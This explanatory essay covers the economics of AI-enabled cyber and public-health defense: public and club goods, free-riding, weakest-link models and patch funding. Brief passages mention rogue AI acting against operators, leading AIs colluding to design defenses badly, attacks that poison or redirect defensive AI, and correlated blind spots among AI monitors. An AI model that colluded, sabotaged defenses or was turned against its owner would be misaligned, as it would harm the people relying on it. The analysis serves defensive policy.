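# Underinvestment in AI-enabled defense as a public good

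## What AI-enabled defense is and why markets may supply too little of it

AI-enabled defense is the use of AI to prevent, detect, withstand or recover from attacks and other large harms, whether caused by people or by AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. It includes work in computer security and public health. Markets may supply too little of it because whoever pays for it often shares the benefit with many people who pay nothing.

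Software security supplies the clearest example. In spring 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested its code with Claude Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) from the company Anthropic. Version 150 of Firefox then shipped with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can use, according to HotHardware's *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

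Intrusion detection is the search for attackers who are breaking into a network or already inside it. Suppose a hospital's payroll computer, which normally exchanges data only with a bank, starts copying patient records at 3 a.m. A model of the hospital's ordinary traffic can flag the change and put it at the top of the alerts that staff review. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, describes both uses, spotting anomalies and sorting alerts, and adds that the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled settings.

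In public health, the Toronto company BlueDot runs software that scans news reports in many languages for signs of disease. On December 31, 2019, BlueDot warned its clients about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, a mailing list with human moderators, carried the news at about the same time, so the software provided little or no extra warning. AI has also helped with medical countermeasures, meaning the drugs, vaccines and tests used against an outbreak. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used an AI-assisted search of biomedical findings to propose baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug later reduced deaths in large trials.

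### The hopeful argument

Many people in AI expect defenses like these to keep malicious users and rogue systems in check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in 2024 that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police or armies. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) similarly recommends that the United States build AI systems that actively fight malicious uses of AI, as well as trying to restrict the technology.

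There is a serious technical case for AI-enabled defense, and it overturns an old calculation that favored attackers because they need only one bug, while defenders must find nearly all of them. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) considers a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but has probably missed the one the attacker found. The paper puts the chance of having caught it at 10%, but its own assumptions give about 1%, which makes the defender's position even worse.

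Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* replies, in effect, that AI can exhaust the supply of bugs: "The defects are finite." Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of costly human effort finding one bug that automatic tools would miss. That advantage shrinks when every bug is cheap to find. On Anderson's toy numbers, a defender needs about 4.6 billion hours of testing for a 99% chance of finding any given bug, which is absurd for human testers but at least conceivable for machines. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, so what changed was the cost of finding them.

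*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other advantages defenders have: they decide how their own networks are laid out, can watch them, and outnumber attackers.

The case for AI-enabled defense is weaker against rogue AI than against criminals. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post, points out that a defensive AI must obey the law while its opponent need not, and concludes that the balance between offense and defense is uncertain. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies to the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who had placed his hopes in defensive technology. The post argues that if the best AIs had allied with one another, they would also be designing the defenses and could design them badly. Buterin's hope therefore depends on the industry having many independent AI systems as well as on the technology itself.

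Even if the technical case holds, at least for software, somebody still has to buy the billions of hours, check the fixes and get them onto users' machines before attackers arrive. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already set similar conditions: AI must do the defensive tasks reliably, and defenders must keep up with faster discoveries. Meeting these conditions depends partly on money. Taxpayers fund the police and armies in LeCun's comparison, rather than each household buying as much protection as it wants.

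In the Mythos case, Anthropic restricted early access to the model and covered part of the cost by committing $100 million in usage credits to the participating organizations. That is a gift, and nothing in the hopeful argument shows that gifts will be large enough or reach the right places. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a 2026 forum post, asks who "us" is when people say that good AI will defend us. It surely includes frontier labs and large enterprises, but it is much less obvious that it includes a three-person startup, a local school, or the sole maintainer of an open-source project.

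### The economic terms

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can practically keep out people who do not pay. An hour of a security analyst's time is a private good, meaning it is both rival and excludable, because the analyst cannot spend the same hour on two networks and can refuse to work without a fee. A repair to freely available software is a public good, because a million firms can use it as easily as one and nobody can practically charge them. BlueDot's warning was a club good, since the company could share it with any number of clients and withhold it from everybody else. Many defenses mix these features.

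The private benefit of a defense is what the person paying for it gains, and the social benefit is what everyone gains, including the payer. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. Free-riding means enjoying protection that others pay for while contributing little or nothing.

An early example in computing came from the economist Hal Varian. In 2000, attackers took over large numbers of ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. In Anderson's retelling of Varian's point, a computer user might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop that machine from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. This is sensible behavior for the user, because the $1 would protect someone else.

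The same reasoning applies to how much a firm spends on defense. It keeps spending as long as the next dollar saves it at least a dollar. It doesn't count what that dollar would save its customers, suppliers and neighbors, so it stops too early from society's point of view. Underinvestment here means that another dollar of defense would prevent more than a dollar of harm, but nobody spends it because too little of the saving goes to whoever would pay.

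### A shared library that nobody repairs

Suppose a thousand firms build their products on the same free software library, a package of ready-made code. An AI system could scan the library and repair its flaws for $500,000, including the cost of human checking. The repair would save each firm $2,000 by preventing break-ins. The total savings would be $2 million, four times the cost of the repair. But no firm would pay for the repair alone, because it would spend $500,000 to save $2,000.

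They could split the bill at $500 each, which would leave every firm $1,500 better off. But a firm can keep its $500 and still get the repaired library if the others raise enough without it. If the others fall far short, its $500 achieves nothing. Paying makes sense only in the unlikely case that the firm's contribution determines whether the repair is funded. So each firm waits, and the library stays broken even though they all want it fixed.

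In general, write *C* for the cost of the defense, *b* for the benefit to each user and *n* for the number of users. The trouble arises when

*b* < *C* < *n* × *b*.

The left side means that no user will pay alone, and the right side means that the defense is worth having. The more users there are, the wider this range becomes. This weakens one of the advantages listed above, that defenders outnumber attackers. Their numbers help only if they act, and a larger group makes it easier for each defender to leave the job to the rest.

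The formula also shows when the problem goes away. If one large firm stood to save $600,000, it would pay for the repair itself, and the other 999 firms' free riding would do no harm. If AI cut the cost of the repair from $500,000 to $1,500, any single firm would gain by doing it alone, though some might still wait, hoping another would go first. Cheaper AI can therefore reduce the market failure as well as the cost of repairs. The size of the reduction depends on the costs that remain, such as checking the fixes and persuading people to install them.

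The example's $2 million figure understates the social benefit because it counts only what the firms save. Their customers lose money in break-ins too.

### Where the economic view of security came from

Bank fraud led Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to doubt engineers' long-held view that insecurity was a technical problem, to be solved with better encryption or access controls. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it nearly impossible to meet. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud.

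Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that this had puzzled him for years, until Varian explained it over dinner in May 2000 as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British banks were careless because the law allowed it. Anderson built the idea into his 2001 paper, which argued that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical weakness does.

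In *The Economics of Information Security* (*Science*, 2006), Anderson and Moore compared network insecurity to air pollution and traffic congestion because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. They also observed that protection often depends on the efforts of many parties, and later economists and computer scientists have modeled this dependence in detail.

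### Telling underinvestment from its look-alikes

The size of a firm's security budget alone doesn't show whether the firm is underinvesting. The American banks spent less and were better protected, and a firm with a large budget can spend heavily on protecting itself but nothing on reducing the harm it passes to others.

Declining to buy a defensive tool can be good judgment rather than underinvestment, because some tools do not work and AI tools can add risks of their own. CSIS describes attackers who corrupt the data that a defensive system relies on, or who feed it text worded to turn it against its owner. A utility that waits until someone has shown that a tool survives such attacks may be doing the right thing for its customers.

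Slow adoption is harder to classify. If a firm would gain from a tool by itself but has not yet installed it, the delay is ordinary inertia, and time or advice may fix it. But some protections are useful only once many others have adopted them. Anderson and Moore give the example of more secure versions of the protocols that direct internet traffic, which existed for years while networks waited for one another to adopt them. Two other security protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread widely because each firm that installed them benefited internally right away. If a firm would not gain by adopting a protection alone, its delay is a product of externalities.

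CSIS expects open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities to lag because they often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". These are separate problems, and a discount on an AI tool will not much help a water utility that has nobody on staff who can run it. A utility that feels no urgency because its customers would bear most of the damage has the problem Varian described.

### What would count as evidence

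Every number is given in the library example, but in real cases someone who claims underinvestment has to show that the defense reduces harm, that preventing this harm is worth more than the defense costs, and that potential buyers would keep too little of the gain to buy it. Showing that the defense reduces harm is usually the hardest part.

The most persuasive evidence of underinvestment would come from a change in who pays. Suppose a government pays for a defense that firms had declined to buy, and total losses then fall by more than the government spent. If the firms' own savings would not have covered the cost, the market was underinvesting in that defense. Total losses must include those from displacement, since attackers may move from the newly protected targets to others. A shift in legal liability can serve the same purpose. The comparison of American and European banks comes close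 to such a test, but it is rough because the countries differed in other ways, and it revealed carelessness more than small budgets.

A large loss from a cyberattack does not by itself show that someone spent too little on defense. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through an update to a popular accounting program and disabled companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. Khalid, in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, treats this as the result of a software vendor rationally spending too little on security because others would bear the losses. That may well be right, but the size of the loss shows only what was at stake, not which precaution would have prevented the attack, what it would have cost, or whether the vendor knew of it and turned it down.

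Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) argue in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* that private organizations systematically underinvest in security. They compare security to vaccination, which also protects people other than the recipient. (Their definition of "non-excludable" describes a non-rival good, but this doesn't undermine the argument.) But they also say that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, or whether computer users are safer than they were the year before. Without those numbers, their claim of underinvestment is a reasonable deduction from theory, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

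They do suggest measuring successful attacks over time, the delay between a break-in and its discovery, and how many systems in use still contain known flaws. They also report that there is already some evidence that organizations that install patches faster face lower risk. Faster patching may not be the cause, because these organizations probably do many other things well.

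## Which AI-enabled defenses are private, club or public goods

Whether a market will supply an AI-enabled defense depends partly on whether the defense is rival and whether it is excludable. Both are easy to judge for an hour of an analyst's time or a fix to free software, but many defenses are harder to classify.

### Where the categories come from

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment. Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, says Musgrave first combined the two tests into one definition in 1969.

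Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good is worth having. A buyer of a private good compares its price with their own benefit. With a public good, everybody benefits from the same unit, so the right amount is the one at which the benefits of one more unit, added up over all users, equal its cost:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = *c*.

Suppose an extra hour of AI scanning on a shared software library costs $300 and saves each of a thousand firms 50 cents. The hour is worth buying because it saves $500 in total, and further hours are worth buying until the total saving from the next one falls to $300. Samuelson doubted that people would reveal such benefits honestly, since each of them gains by pretending to have little interest and letting others pay. He concluded that governments had to step in.

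James Buchanan disagreed, and Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the theory of clubs to this disagreement. Buchanan accepted that people free-ride in large groups, where nobody expects their behavior to influence anyone else's, but he thought people in small groups adjust to one another and sometimes cooperate without a government. His 1965 theory described clubs, whose members share the cost of a good and exclude everyone else from using it.

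A club has to decide how many members to admit. Essential Scholars (2023) uses the example of a shared swimming pool, where each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but also crowds the pool. In a club that shares threat information, the equivalent of crowding is that each new member makes a leak to attackers a little more likely. Suppose a hundred companies share a $1 million feed and pay $10,000 each. A 101st member would save each of them about $99, so they should turn it away if the added risk of a leak would cost each of them more than $99 in expected losses.

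Few real goods fit the categories perfectly. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan called the usual definition of a pure public good "highly restrictive".

### Ten defenses sorted by the two tests

In a managed security service, an outside firm watches its clients' networks for a fee. A detection rule describes a sign of an attack in a form that security software can search for. A memory-safe rewrite moves a program into a language that prevents a common class of memory errors. Metagenomic detection reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect pathogens nobody was looking for. Air cleaning and drugs need not contain AI, but an AI system's outbreak warning is of little use unless people have protections like these ready.

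| Defense | Rival? | Excludable? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor on a company's own network | Yes. Computing time and staff attention spent on one network cannot go to another. | Yes. The company chooses what to monitor. | Private, with some benefit to business partners |
| Managed security service | Partly. An analyst's hour serves one client, but a lesson from one client's break-in can protect them all. | Yes, by contract. | Private for analysts' time, club for shared lessons |
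| Threat-information feed for members | No. Another reader leaves the information intact. | Yes, through logins, unless a member leaks it. | Club |
| Restricted access to a frontier model | Partly. Queries consume computing power, but the model does not wear out. | Yes. The developer controls the accounts. | Club, with a private component |
| Patch to an open-source library | No. Any number of users can install it. | No. Anyone can download it. | Public |
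| Published detection rule | No. Any number of defenders can use it, though attackers can read it and adapt. | No. | Public, but it may not stay useful for long |
| Memory-safe rewrite of common code | No. Copies cost almost nothing. | No if the code is open, yes if a vendor sells it. | Public or club |
| Wastewater or metagenomic outbreak detection | No for the warning, yes for the laboratory's capacity. | Only while the operator withholds the results. | Public when published, club when sold to subscribers |
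| Indoor air cleaning | No, until the room is crowded. | Yes, at the door. | Club for the occupants, with less disease outside as a public benefit |
| Stockpiled drug | Yes. A dose treats one patient. | Yes. The owner decides who gets it. | Private for each dose, though treatment may slow the spread for everyone |

Running a monitor on a particular network is a private good, because it takes computing time and people to look at the alerts. The detection program itself is a club good, because software is easy to copy and a vendor can sell the same program to a thousand firms. Rosenzweig's *Cybersecurity and Public Goods* (2011) also classed firewalls and intrusion detection systems as private, but for a weaker reason. It argued that they are rival because using them affects other people, which is an externality rather than rivalry.

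Restricted model access is the most mixed case. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for early use of Claude Mythos paid for computing power, which is a rival good. But club members can use their access to produce public goods. Mozilla had access that most software makers lacked, and the repairs it made with the model protect anyone who installs the new Firefox.

The drug also consists of two goods, a formula and the doses made from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, and particular steam engines, which are private goods. Any number of factories can use a drug's formula unless a patent stops them, but two patients can't take the same pill. AI that speeds up the search for drugs produces more formulas, but somebody still has to buy the doses, and buying them before an outbreak raises separate problems.

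### How disclosure changes the category

A single finding can pass through three of the categories. Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to discover a flaw in a popular web server. Information isn't normally rival, because sharing it doesn't use it up, but a secret flaw loses value as more people exploit it, since any attack may alert the server's maker. So while the flaw is secret, it is much like a private good, and the researcher can sell it to a single buyer, honest or not.

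If the researcher instead tells the maker and a few large users, who agree to keep quiet while they prepare a patch, the report becomes a club good because they can all use it without using it up, while everyone else is excluded. It becomes a public good when the maker releases the patch and publishes the details. This also informs attackers, who can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, so people who are slow to install it may temporarily be in more danger than before.

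Some organizations release members-only information to the public on a timetable. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC, circulates threat information among American state and local governments. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, sets out the terms in its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. Members receive finished analyses about two weeks before the public gets a version without the sensitive details. Security advisories typically go public within 72 hours of reaching members. Some technical clues, such as signs of a particular intrusion, become freely available once they no longer turn up in members' active cases. Members therefore pay partly for earlier access, which is worth more the faster attackers move.

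Goods can also move from open to closed. Radio broadcasts were once a public good because anybody with a receiver could listen, but digital technology later let broadcasters shut out people who didn't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a suggestion that government provision can make a good public, because a supplier who already has government money has no reason to exclude anyone. MS-ISAC roughly fits this description, since every eligible government could join for free until the federal money that covered the cost ran out in 2025 and the center introduced fees.

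Whether a good is private, club or public is therefore partly a choice. A company whose AI finds a flaw can sell the report, share it within a group or give it away.

### Scarce inputs to shared defenses

Everyone can use a patch at once, but making one takes rival inputs: computing power, expert reviewers and the time of a maintainer, who decides which changes enter an open-source project.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this kind of scarcity into a mathematical model of attack and defense. Adding a new system to a company's monitoring doesn't reduce the records coming from the old ones. What runs short is the capacity to interpret the records and act on them. If *s* is the total capacity and *N* the number of systems, the model gives each system

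*s* / *N*^ρ,

where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 100 analyst-hours a day and monitors 100 systems. At ρ = 1 each system gets one hour, as when people must read every alert. At ρ = 0.5 each gets the equivalent of ten hours. At ρ = 0 each gets the full hundred, because an automated process handles another system almost as easily as the last.

AI can reduce dilution, but probably not eliminate it, by doing work that used to require an analyst. Bono notes that defenders, unlike attackers, must fix the flaws they find without breaking other software or taking essential systems offline. If AI makes finding flaws much easier than fixing them safely, reports will pile up waiting to be checked.

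A volunteer maintainer's inbox belongs to a fourth category, the common-pool resource, which is rival but hard to exclude people from. The standard example is a fishing ground. If the maintainer has ten hours a week and needs half an hour to assess each report of a flaw, they can handle twenty reports. Anyone can send a twenty-first, with almost no effort if an AI wrote it, and it will displace one that might have been more important. Rosenzweig points out that users of a common pool can sometimes govern it themselves, as Maine's lobstermen do by limiting their catches, but that this works best when the users are few and care about their reputations. Open-source projects that accept reports from strangers often meet neither condition.

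Experts are scarce, so the makers of public goods must compete for them with the buyers of private ones. The National Interest's *Cybersecurity* (2018) describes specialists leaving government for companies that pay much more. A grant to improve shared code may therefore buy less than its sponsors expect, and some of the money may only draw reviewers away from other useful projects.

### Whether cybersecurity as a whole is a public good

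Dykstra and Yurcik argue that the United States needs a public health system for computers. They start with the 1854 cholera outbreak in London, when John Snow mapped the deaths, saw that they clustered around one water pump, and prompted officials to remove its handle. No single household could have seen that pattern. Organizations today have a similar problem, because each mostly sees attacks on its own systems, while attackers try their methods on many targets and learn what works. Dykstra and Yurcik want the federal government to collect standardized data on attacks, much as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does for diseases.

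The comparison is strongest for published statistics about attacks, which would pass both tests for a public good. They would also give AI systems more data for finding patterns across many networks. The paper argues that computers are easier to study than people in one respect: technicians can wipe and restart an infected machine, which makes it easier to try a treatment and measure the result.

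Their broader claim of underinvestment rests on ordinary security spending. When a bank strengthens its defenses, attackers must develop new methods, which raises the cost of attacking others too, and the bank can't charge for that benefit. This shows that the bank's security has an externality, but not that it is a public good. A beekeeper's bees may pollinate the orchard next door, but honey is still a private good. The difference affects the remedy. A bank already buys a good deal of security for itself, so a modest subsidy may be enough to make it buy more, whereas a public good may attract no private money at all.

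In *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, Powell (2005) uses evidence from the financial industry to argue that it is not. If security were a purely public good, firms would wait for others to pay for it instead of devoting so much money and staff to it, and in general they do not appear to wait. Rosenzweig agrees that financial firms' behavior suggests a largely private good, but describes cybersecurity as a bundle of goods and thinks one of them, information about threats and vulnerabilities, is clearly public.

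Powell's evidence shows that security isn't purely a public good, but it doesn't show that firms spend enough on the parts that are public. A bank could spend heavily on guarding its own network and nothing on securing the open-source code it runs. American banks are also a favorable case for Powell's argument, because the law made them bear most losses from disputed withdrawals, while many other firms can leave more of the damage to other people.

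Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) write in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* that private companies provide most cybersecurity, but that some of it works like a public good, such as a patch that helps every user of a program. This seems the most accurate description, because most security spending probably protects its buyer, and sellers can withhold what they sell.

In 2019, the philosopher Taddeo asked instead which parts of the field society *should* treat as public goods. She considered robustness, a system's ability to keep working despite errors and bad inputs, to be currently a club good, because careful design and testing cost money and only some buyers get the result. She wanted governments to set standards and bear some of the cost so that everyone could have adequately robust technology. She opposed treating attack detection and response as public goods. Detection can involve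 scanning people's emails or recording their mouse movements, and she feared that the label "public good" would make such surveillance too easy to justify. Responses can escalate, especially if companies hack back.

Taddeo's argument is about rights and safety, so it doesn't determine who can be kept from using a defense. But it matters for AI-enabled defense, much of which is detection. A government could accept that the market supplies too little monitoring and still have good reasons not to pay for more.

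### What the categories predict about who pays

The theory predicts that users will buy private defenses for themselves if they bear the losses from going without, but users often don't bear those losses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for enterprises that don't properly account for the risk attackers pose to them. These enterprises may not adopt even a purely private defense, however good AI makes it.

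Club defenses should attract paying members, but the fee will keep out some who would have benefited. MS-ISAC offers a rare before-and-after comparison. It had 18,574 members, including every state, on the day its federal funding ended. About eight months later, in June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that 5,618 remained, a fall of about 70%. Poverty was not the only reason for the fall. Some states had already passed their budgets for the year, and Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the price. The center also softened the effect for the poorest by giving free or discounted places to 254 of its 1,592 smallest members.

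Excluding a town from an information feed it would have used is wasteful, since adding one more reader costs almost nothing, although providing staff support does cost more. Exclusion may also harm others. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, most of the threat intelligence that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sent to state and local governments used to originate in data that MS-ISAC gathered from such governments. If enough of them leave, both the remaining members and CISA will have less data to work with. So far, the center reports only slight dips in its data.

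Bono calls this pooling across organizations a public good and expects the market to undersupply it, though he argues this by analogy rather than deriving it from his model. If the operator can withhold the results from outsiders, the pooling is better described as a club good, and underinvestment should be less severe. A large security company, for example, can gather signals from all its customers and recover the cost through its prices. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, likewise expected firms acting alone to produce too little security information, and proposed collective organizations that would protect the information they produced. This protection gives members a reason to pay but keeps the information from everyone else.

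Nobody has much reason to pay for a common-pool resource such as a maintainer's attention, so in theory people will overuse it until someone limits access or pays for more hours.

The likely funders of public goods are governments, donors and the occasional firm with enough at stake to act alone. Which governments have reason to pay depends on how far the benefit reaches. A city's wastewater monitoring helps its own residents first, so local taxpayers have some reason to fund it, even if an early warning would also help the rest of the world. A patch to a widely used software library protects people in every country, so each national government, like each firm, can wait for others to pay. But there are far fewer governments than firms, which by Buchanan's reasoning should make it easier for them to cooperate.

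## How one defender's effort changes the safety of others

If two firms each spend $1 million on security, each may make the other safer, or one firm's spending may achieve nothing. The outcome depends on how their efforts combine, which can't be determined just from whether a defense is a private, club or public good.

### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough.

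Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies these rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defenses. If builders pile stones on a single wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If each builder has their own stretch of wall, attackers will climb over the lowest one. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

Varian gives each defender the payoff

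*P*(*F*(*x*))*v* − *cx*.

*F*(*x*) is the defenders' combined effort, which is the sum, minimum or maximum of their individual efforts. *P* is the resulting probability that the system works. The defender gains *v* if it works, and *cx* is the cost of the defender's own effort.

Suppose a shared system is worth $1.6 million to a large company and $0.9 million to a small one. Each unit of effort costs either company $100,000, and *F* units of combined effort keep the system safe with probability *F*/(1 + *F*). The probability is 50% for one unit, 67% for two, 75% for three and 80% for four. Acting alone, the large company would buy three units, since a fourth would be worth only $80,000 to it, and the small company would buy two.

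| Rule | What the companies do | Chance of safety | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The large company buys 3 units and the small one buys none | 75% | 4 units in total, for 80% |
| Weakest link | Each buys the same amount, up to 2 units | At most 67% | About 2.5 units each, for 72% |
| Best shot | The large company buys 3 units alone, or the small one buys 2 alone | 75% or 67% | One company buys 4 units, for 80% |

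Under total effort, the small company free-rides completely. Varian shows more generally that the defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, *v*/*c*, makes all the effort. The total is always too low because that defender ignores what the others gain. The fourth unit in the example is worth $125,000 to the two companies together, but neither will buy it.

The work may also cost more than it needs to, because the party that does it is the one with the most to gain relative to its cost, which may not be the party with the lowest cost. A bank, for example, might pay for AI scanning that an AI company could have done for far less.

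Free-riding doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because a company that cuts its own effort lowers its own safety. The large company only matches the small one's effort. Any level from zero to two units is stable if both companies choose it, since neither gains by raising its effort alone. Varian expects them to settle on the highest of these levels because both prefer it. If the companies were identical, that outcome would also be the best joint plan.

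This helps explain why Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule. He used the rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everybody doing their duty. But milder underprovision doesn't mean more safety. Varian finds that when defenders' costs vary, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include both somebody who can do the job cheaply and somebody who can barely do it.

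Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the most motivated defender doing the work, but the two are not quite equivalent in the example. If the small company has already bought two units, the large one can't add a third to them and must buy three of its own. That would cost $300,000 for an improvement worth $133,000 to it, so it relies on the small company's weaker effort. This leaves the two companies a combined $133,000 worse off than under the best joint plan, compared with $25,000 under total effort and $19,000 in the best weakest-link outcome.

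Safety can also depend on who decides first. Under total effort, the large company would gain by announcing, before the small one decided, that it would contribute nothing. If the small company believed this, it would buy its two units, and the chance of safety would fall from 75% to 67%. Varian proves that a total-effort system is never more reliable when defenders choose in turn than when they choose at the same time, and it may be less reliable.

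### Finding flaws and installing patches

Once someone has found and reported a flaw in shared software, finding it again adds nothing. Discovering a single flaw is therefore close to a best-shot problem. Mozilla's tests of Firefox fit this description.

But a large program has many flaws, and different searchers find different ones. Discovery across the whole program is therefore closer to the total-effort case, as in Anderson's bug-hunting arithmetic, where the outcome depends on the total hours of testing.

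Which rule fits better depends on how similar the AI tools are. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of catching a flaw. Ten independent searches would all miss it about one time in a thousand, but ten searches with exactly the same blind spots would miss it half the time, as often as a single search.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, make a similar calculation for AI monitors built on the same underlying model. If the monitors' errors have correlation *r*, then averaging the readings of *N* monitors leaves a fraction

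(1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*

of the error variance of a single monitor. With *r* = 0.3, ten monitors leave 37% of the variance and a hundred still leave 31%. At that point, money for another copy would be better spent on a different kind of monitor. The same reasoning should apply to scanners that look for flaws.

Installing patches is harder to classify. Within one company's network it is often a weakest-link problem, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine to reach the others. Across the internet it is closer to total effort, since each unpatched machine gives attackers another place to attack from.

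Varian's total-effort result only partly applies here because it assumes that one defender's work can replace another's. A bank with a lot to lose can pay for extra scanning of shared code, but it normally can't install the resulting patches on a hospital's computers, so a hospital that doesn't install them itself may have nobody to free-ride on.

In 2021, attackers used four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organizations' email, to break into more than 30,000 American organizations. Microsoft had to write the patches only once, but each organization had to install them. According to Khalid, many lacked the expertise or resources to respond properly, and some outside firms that managed clients' servers delayed the patches while they tested them for compatibility. Slow installation explains only part of the damage, because the attackers had compromised thousands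 of servers before the patches came out.

A few large funders can therefore do a lot of good by supporting AI-enabled discovery, but a very large number of people, including the least capable, have to install the patches. Progress on discovery also makes installation more urgent, because attackers can study a published patch. If AI tools could test patches against each organization's own systems, they would help with installation, which a central funder can't do alone.

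### When protection depends on the neighbors

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The bag containing it had started in Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. An airline that screened all its own passengers' bags would still have been exposed to bags from other airlines.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modeled this problem and also applied the model to computer networks. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* that starts on its own premises. Protection costs *c* and removes this risk. But if a neighboring firm is unprotected, the loss can also spread from there with probability *q*, and the firm's own protection doesn't stop it.

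If the neighbor is protected, the firm should invest when

*c* < *pL*.

If the neighbor is unprotected, the firm should invest only when

*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*).

The extra factor appears because the model assumes a firm can suffer the loss only once. If the neighbor's breach will cause that loss anyway, the firm gains nothing by preventing a breach of its own systems.

An early draft by Kunreuther and Heal used *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2. With a loss of $10 million and protection costing $0.9 million, each firm's expected cost is:

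| | Neighbor invests | Neighbor does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests** | $0.9 million | $2.9 million |
| **Firm does not invest** | $1.0 million | $2.8 million |

Investing saves the firm $0.1 million if its neighbor also invests, but costs it an extra $0.1 million if the neighbor doesn't. "All invest" and "none invest" are therefore both stable, although each firm pays $1.9 million more when none invest.

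The cost of protection determines which kind of problem the firms have. Below $0.8 million, each invests regardless of what the other does. Between $0.8 million and $1 million, they have the coordination problem shown in the table, which a credible promise to invest from one firm would solve. Between $1 million and $2.8 million, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both invested, but each does better by not investing even if the other invests, so a promise from the other firm doesn't help. AI that cut the cost from $0.9 million to $0.7 million would remove the coordination problem.

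The bad outcome is only as plausible as the assumption that a second attack adds no further loss. That assumption is reasonable for a bomb on a plane or an attack that puts a company out of business, but less so for everyday data theft, since a company robbed twice usually loses more than one robbed once. If a second breach did as much damage as the first, protection would be worth $1 million to each firm whatever its neighbor did, so both would invest at a cost of $0.9 million.

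The example also assumes the neighbor is twice as dangerous to the firm as the firm's own weaknesses. This could be true of a supplier that attackers pass through to reach a richer target. For ordinary computer viruses, Kunreuther and Heal assume *q* is no larger than *p*. If both were 0.1, the range of costs in which both outcomes are stable would be half as wide, from $0.9 million to $1 million.

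Larger networks make the bad outcome harder to escape. A bomb can explode on only one plane, but a virus can spread from one computer to all the others. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, a firm with *k* unprotected neighbors should invest only if

*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)^*k*.

With the same numbers, a firm would pay at most about $134,000 for protection if it had nine unprotected neighbors, and about $14,000 if it had 19. The limit approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbors grows. If all its neighbors were protected, the firm would pay up to $1 million, however many it had.

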